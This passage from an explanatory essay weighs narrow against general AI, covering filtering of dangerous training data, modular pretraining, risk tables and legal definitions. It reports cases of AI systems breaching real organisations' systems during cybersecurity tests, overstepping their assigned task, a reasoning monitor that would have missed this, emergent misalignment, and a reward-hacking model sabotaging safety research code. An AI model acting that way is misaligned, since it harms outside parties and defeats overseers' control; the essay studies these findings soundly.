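| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
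| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

Even for the largest model, this would cost less than $80. Catching up took less than half a percent of the compute used in pretraining, which was roughly 5,700 exaFLOPs, counting six operations per parameter per token. Most of the missing data is public, so finding it is less of an obstacle than finding dangerous text might be.

Larger models needed more training to catch up, both in total and as a share of their original training tokens. But Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank as their language models grew. The two results make it hard to predict how durable filtering would be in a leading model, which is far larger than any of these.

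### What filtering does to the correlations

Among ordinary models, knowledge of dangerous biology rises with other scientific knowledge, as Epoch AI's data showed. The filtering experiments show how much this correlation depends on what developers put into the training data. Suppose a test of dangerous biology correlates with general capability at 0.9. Half of all developers then start filtering, and their models all score at the level of random guessing, two standard deviations below the old average. If these models are otherwise as capable as the rest, the correlation across all models falls to 0.37, even though the skills still depend on one another in the same way.

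Filtering also helps show whether larger models improve through a shared ability or by learning more about each subject separately. Maiwald and colleagues compared models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the rank correlation for non-viral proteins by 0.23, with or without filtering. For viral proteins, it rose by 0.20 without filtering but by only 0.07 in models trained on no viral proteins. About a third of the improvement on viral proteins therefore carried over from other proteins, and the rest required data on viruses.

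*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data fell further behind on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

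Roland and colleagues were looking for a way to give different customers different knowledge without training a separate model for each. In their design, each layer has a large core network and a small module for every restricted subject:

output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(x).

Here x is the layer's input, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, text on virology always trained the virology module but trained the core only about half the time, so much of the virology knowledge ended up in the module. Switching the module off had nearly the same effect as filtering virology out of the training data. A company could switch it on for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. With four restricted subjects, one training run replaced the five that data filtering would have required.

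These results suggest that factual knowledge is much closer to Burnham's contingent world than to his deep one. A model can be good at physics and law without knowing virology, because it can't work out most facts about viruses from facts about physics. But the models were small, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

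Filtering also removes only the abilities that a model can't learn from the rest of the data. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out those about deadlines. It still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training, presumably because the other stories contained most of the same words and grammar.

This may be why filtering works badly against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can produce an insult without any special knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Even for knowledge, results vary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found filtering ineffective in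 gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and adds that developers rarely publish enough about their filters to explain such differences.

### Supplying what the model never learned

A filtered model can still use the missing material if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the abstracts, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

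The test questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The test shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact, but a real project would also require knowing what to search for, which sources to trust and what a paper leaves out. *Open Technical Problems* points out that experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field online, so a filtered model might be at a similar disadvantage. The paper reports no known direct test of this in large models. The result would matter a great deal because leading models now routinely search the web.

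O'Brien and colleagues point out that if search alone made up for the missing knowledge, the model might not be adding much, since people can search too. They also see a possible benefit, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted library for trusted users, while everyone else uses the model without the library.

General ability could also help a model rebuild a missing subject from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further on measurements of non-viral proteins. Its rank correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.14 to 0.21, but the unfiltered model still scored 0.09 higher after the same training. The filtered model therefore recovered some ability from permitted data, but much less than it would have gained from the missing proteins.

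The filtered models needed little training to catch up, but this is limited evidence that general ability makes relearning fast, because the unfiltered models had also spent only a small part of their training on viral proteins. A fairer test would compare how much viral data each model needed to reach the same level.

### Hacking and programming

Cyberattacks are much harder to leave out. To find a vulnerability, an attacker has to read a program closely and notice a case that its author overlooked, which is also how programmers find ordinary bugs. A model learns this skill largely from training data that its developers want to keep. Defenders need the skill too, since they have to find a weakness before they can repair it.

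Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company avoided training the model, which it released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, but that the model still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that is stronger at cybersecurity, at finding vulnerabilities, but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks.

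In one test, models had to turn known types of crash in the Firefox browser into working attacks. *It was in the system card*, onyxdigital's blog post about Anthropic's published results, reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Like Opus 5, Opus 4.8 was not trained on cybersecurity tasks, so Opus 5 probably did better than Opus 4.8 because it is better at programming and at long tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives a similar explanation, and Anthropic has explained the cybersecurity skills of its smaller Sonnet 5 model in the same way.

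This looks like the deep world, at least within computing. Improving the models' programming also improved their hacking, whether or not the company wanted that. But the two skills don't overlap completely. Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploitation, yet matched or beat it on some general tests, so a difference in general capability probably doesn't explain the gap. Exploitation, the more dangerous half of hacking, may be easier to hold back than the half that defenders use most.

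Anthropic's approach with Opus 5 was also weaker than data filtering, because a company can avoid setting a model hacking exercises and still pretrain it on years of public writing about security. ITPro reports that Anthropic had earlier "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cybersecurity skills while training Opus 4.7. That model was less advanced at hacking than Mythos, but the two differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the effort worked. For Opus 5, Anthropic relies partly on separate classifiers that let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but block requests to exploit them.

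Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity from the training data, and their models became worse at predicting cybersecurity research papers. The researchers kept mainstream programming languages in the core, so this result shows that a model can learn to program without learning what security researchers write about. It doesn't show that the model would be bad at breaking into a computer. To find out, researchers would have to train two models that program equally well, one without any text on security, and compare how well they attack real software. Both models would have to be far more capable than those in the filtering experiments, because a model that programs poorly would fail at hacking even if it had trained on the security text.

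## Whether a narrow system is a safe one

Limiting an AI to one skill protects against some dangers but not others. An AI that escaped human control would need many skills to stay free, so people who want narrow AI for safety reasons are right to assume that a system with only one skill couldn't do much harm in that way. The assumption can fail when a criminal uses the AI, because the crime may require the AI to have only one skill.

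### Which risks need generality

| Risk | What the AI has to do | Breadth it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss of control | Gain access and resources, and adapt when people respond | Many fields |
| An expert makes a weapon | Do the one step the expert can't | One narrow skill |
| A novice makes a weapon | Explain most of the steps and correct mistakes | One whole field, plus language |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Find weaknesses and exploit them | Mostly computing |
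| Fraud and manipulation | Hold a convincing conversation | Language and some knowledge of people |
| Job losses in one occupation | Do that occupation's main tasks | Often one skill |

Even a simple program can get out of control for a while. In 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. A design mistake made it spread much more aggressively than he intended, and it disabled thousands of machines. But it couldn't change its methods when people fought back, and administrators removed it within days. To stay out of control for long, an AI would have to find new computers, money and helpers as people cut off the old ones, and that takes planning across several fields.

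Misuse is different because a person can supply the planning. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that although loss of control depends on AGI, an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs only a model that is good at biology. Its other examples include cyberattacks and helping non-experts build a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material. According to the article, if AI progress stays uneven, the first society-wide harms will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

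Some of these examples are weaker evidence that narrow systems are dangerous than they seem. The article also mentions the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, which may have contributed to several suicides, but GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so this example shows only that an AI can do harm without matching people at everything. The dirty bomb also differs from the biological weapon because a non-expert needs explanations, which a tool like MegaSyn can't give because it only proposes molecules.

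As an invented example, suppose a project has five stages that must all succeed. A novice with a 20% chance at each stage has a 0.03% chance of completing the project. A narrow tool that raises one stage to 90% increases this to only 0.14%, while a general assistant that raises every stage to 80% increases it to 33%. An expert with a 90% chance at four stages and a 5% chance at the fifth has a 3.3% chance overall, and a narrow tool that raises the fifth stage to 90% increases this to 59%. Narrow tools are therefore most dangerous in the hands of people who already have nearly everything they need. There are far fewer of these people than novices, but they are harder to stop.

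### What broad skill added in the cybersecurity tests

Several incidents disclosed in 2026 show what a general model can do when it keeps working on a task that has gone wrong. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published an assessment of the models' behaviour.

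In each test, a model was given a fictional scenario and asked to retrieve secret information from a target computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a real security company's database. In the process, it looked for ways around obstacles that had little to do with hacking, such as needing an email account and a means of payment. Those obstacles would have stopped a program that could only find flaws in source code.

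None of the models seems to have had aims of its own. Anthropic found that they pursued nothing beyond the exercise, didn't work with other agents and didn't hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task, and an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. Anthropic attributes the attacks to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

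These incidents are good evidence that a general model can cause harm outside its assigned task even when it is not trying to escape. They are weaker evidence about lasting loss of control, since nobody was trying to stop the models and the models were not trying to avoid being stopped. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests, and thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

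Training can make such behaviour rarer without making a model narrower. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the successor to Mythos 5, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the difference. But 30% is still high, and safety here depends entirely on the model not taking harmful actions that it could take. A narrow system's safety doesn't depend on this, since a system like AlphaFold would still only predict protein shapes if somebody connected it to the internet by mistake.

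### Whether narrow risks are easier to manage

Supporters of narrow AI can reply to Transformer that a narrow danger is at least easier to name, test and regulate. Keep the Future Human compares tool AI to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill someone, but it does nothing until a person picks it up. Aguirre calls the dangers of tools "risks we can govern", like those of other powerful technologies.

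There is a strong case that narrow systems are easier to test. A protein model takes in sequences and produces sequences or numbers, so researchers can measure how well it predicts the proteins of dangerous viruses, as Maiwald and colleagues did. A general agent can fail in situations that no tester has imagined. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour as bad as Mythos 5's. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the behaviour, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

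Dangerous narrow models can be hard to regulate because they can be small. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took less than a thousandth of the 10²⁵ operations at which rules for the most advanced AI often begin. Many university laboratories could train a model like it, not just the few companies that train the largest general models. Aguirre's proposed caps on computation would therefore do little to limit such models. He wants separate restrictions on what developers may release to the public, since anyone who has a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards.

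Testing also can't separate the useful and dangerous uses of a single ability. MegaSyn could design poisons as well as medicines, because predictions of which molecules are toxic can be used to find those molecules as well as to avoid them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data helps when the model's intended use doesn't require it. A model meant for human proteins can be trained without viral ones, but a vaccine developer needs the viral proteins.

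### Joining narrow tools together

Several narrow tools can together form a broad system. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre favours building systems this way, and expects the combined system to be "both highly general and highly capable" but still under human control.

Whether people would keep control of a system made of narrow tools depends on what calls the tools. If ordinary software calls them in a fixed order, the system can carry out only that procedure. If a person calls them, the system can do anything that person thinks to use them for, but only at human speed, and the person can refuse. If a general model calls them, the system can do everything that model can, with expert skill wherever it has a tool.

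In 2023, Andres Bran and colleagues built a system of the last kind, called ChemCrow, by connecting GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. GPT-4 chose which tool to use and when. The system planned how to make an insect repellent and had a robotic laboratory make it. Chemists judged its chemistry to be better than that of GPT-4 alone. Although GPT-4 was mediocre at chemistry and the tools couldn't plan, the combined system could do some of a chemist's work.

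ChemCrow also points to a weakness in data filtering. A general model whose training data excluded virology could still query a virology tool, though it might choose poor queries or fail to detect wrong answers. A regulator who approved each tool separately could overlook this risk, so rules for dangerous tools have to cover which people and AI systems may use them.

But combining narrow tools produces a general system only if something chooses the tools, checks their results and changes the plan when it fails. If only narrow systems existed, people would do this. The danger is much greater now that capable general models can do it, and Branwen expects users to prefer the arrangement that needs the least supervision.

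### Narrow training with broad effects

Adapting a general model to one task can also change its behavior outside that task. In January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* in *Nature*, about an effect they had first reported a year earlier and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw, and then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

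On eight selected questions, about 20% of answers from the model trained on flawed code were misaligned, such as recommending harmful actions or saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Neither did copies trained on secure code or on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was and applied it beyond coding.

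Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They were able to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine when they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became harmful in general, because that reduced the training error more efficiently than becoming harmful only in medicine. Training on one subject therefore doesn't keep the effects within that subject unless developers take extra steps.

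The developers in these experiments chose harmful training data on purpose, but Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that something similar can happen by accident. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in other settings. When asked to work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case prevented most of the spread, much as saying that the insecure code was for a security class did in Betley and colleagues' experiments.

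The effect is fairly easy to reverse. An OpenAI team restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour with a few hundred good examples. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and one who thinks of a fine-tuned coding model as narrow may test it only on code. Fine-tuning changed how these models used the broad abilities they already had and didn't add new ones, so it couldn't have the same effect on a system without broad abilities, like AlphaFold.

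### How two legal texts define generality

A law that favours narrow AI has to define it or its opposite. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but one of the Act's non-binding explanatory recitals suggests that it covers models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data by methods such as next-token prediction.

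Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, by contrast, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech meets both conditions, but it doesn't count as general-purpose because it can do so little else.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its maker must also assess and reduce serious dangers. A narrow model can't fall into this category, however dangerous it is. Other parts of the Act may still cover it, such as the rules for medical devices.

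The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, covers systems based on their danger as well as their breadth. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The definition in an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have ruled out some of the human-level systems Aguirre wants to allow. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled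 Congress.

The bill would also pause work on all systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new government department had written rules for them. The EU's law uses the same number, but the bill would apply it regardless of how many tasks a system can do. A weather model of that size would face the pause in America, even though it would not count as a general-purpose model in Europe.

A third part of the bill matters most for narrow AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. Roll Call's *AI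 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### A protein model, a coding model and a small chatbot

| System | EU AI Act and guidelines | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Not general-purpose, even if very large | Banned if it helps enough with weapon design |
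| Coding model | Usually general-purpose above 10²³ operations | Banned if it can automate AI research or hack |
| Small chatbot | Unclear, but probably not general-purpose | Allowed, unless its ability to mislead people counts |

The largest version of the protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the Commission's threshold, but it is not general-purpose under the guidelines because it generates proteins rather than language. The American bill would not restrict it for its size but might restrict it for its use. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. However, a model that predicts how viruses mutate could help with both vaccines and weapons, and "uplift" could mean anything from a small convenience to the decisive step. It is hard to see how a protein model "could lead to" superintelligence,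 so the model would escape the ban if courts required that link, but if the list applied by itself, the bill would prohibit a narrow system because of one dangerous skill.

Coding models show that it is hard to judge a system's breadth from how it was made. Code Llama was trained specially for code but can still answer ordinary questions, so it is general-purpose in the EU's sense. The guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the maker of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training computation. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, then trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on another half a trillion and the 70-billion-parameter version on another trillion. These two versions do the same job, but if an outside company had done the extra training, it would have become the maker of only the larger one. The extra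 training took half of the original computation for the larger model and a quarter for the smaller.

Code Llama is too weak to automate AI research, but today's best coding models may not be. The bill's sponsors said when they announced it that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now. A system could have both abilities without knowing any law or medicine. The bill would therefore ban some systems that most people would call narrow, though arguably for good reason, since automated AI research could produce a general one.

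Suppose the small chatbot has a billion parameters and is trained on ten trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10²² operations, which is below the Commission's threshold, but a billion parameters is enough for the recital. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, so whether the chatbot counts as general-purpose depends on how many tasks it does competently, and neither the Act nor the guidelines say how to measure that. The American bill would ignore the chatbot's size and breadth. But even a weak chatbot can convince some people that it is human, and if that counts as a capacity to deceive, the bill would ban a system much less dangerous than many protein models. Its makers could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.
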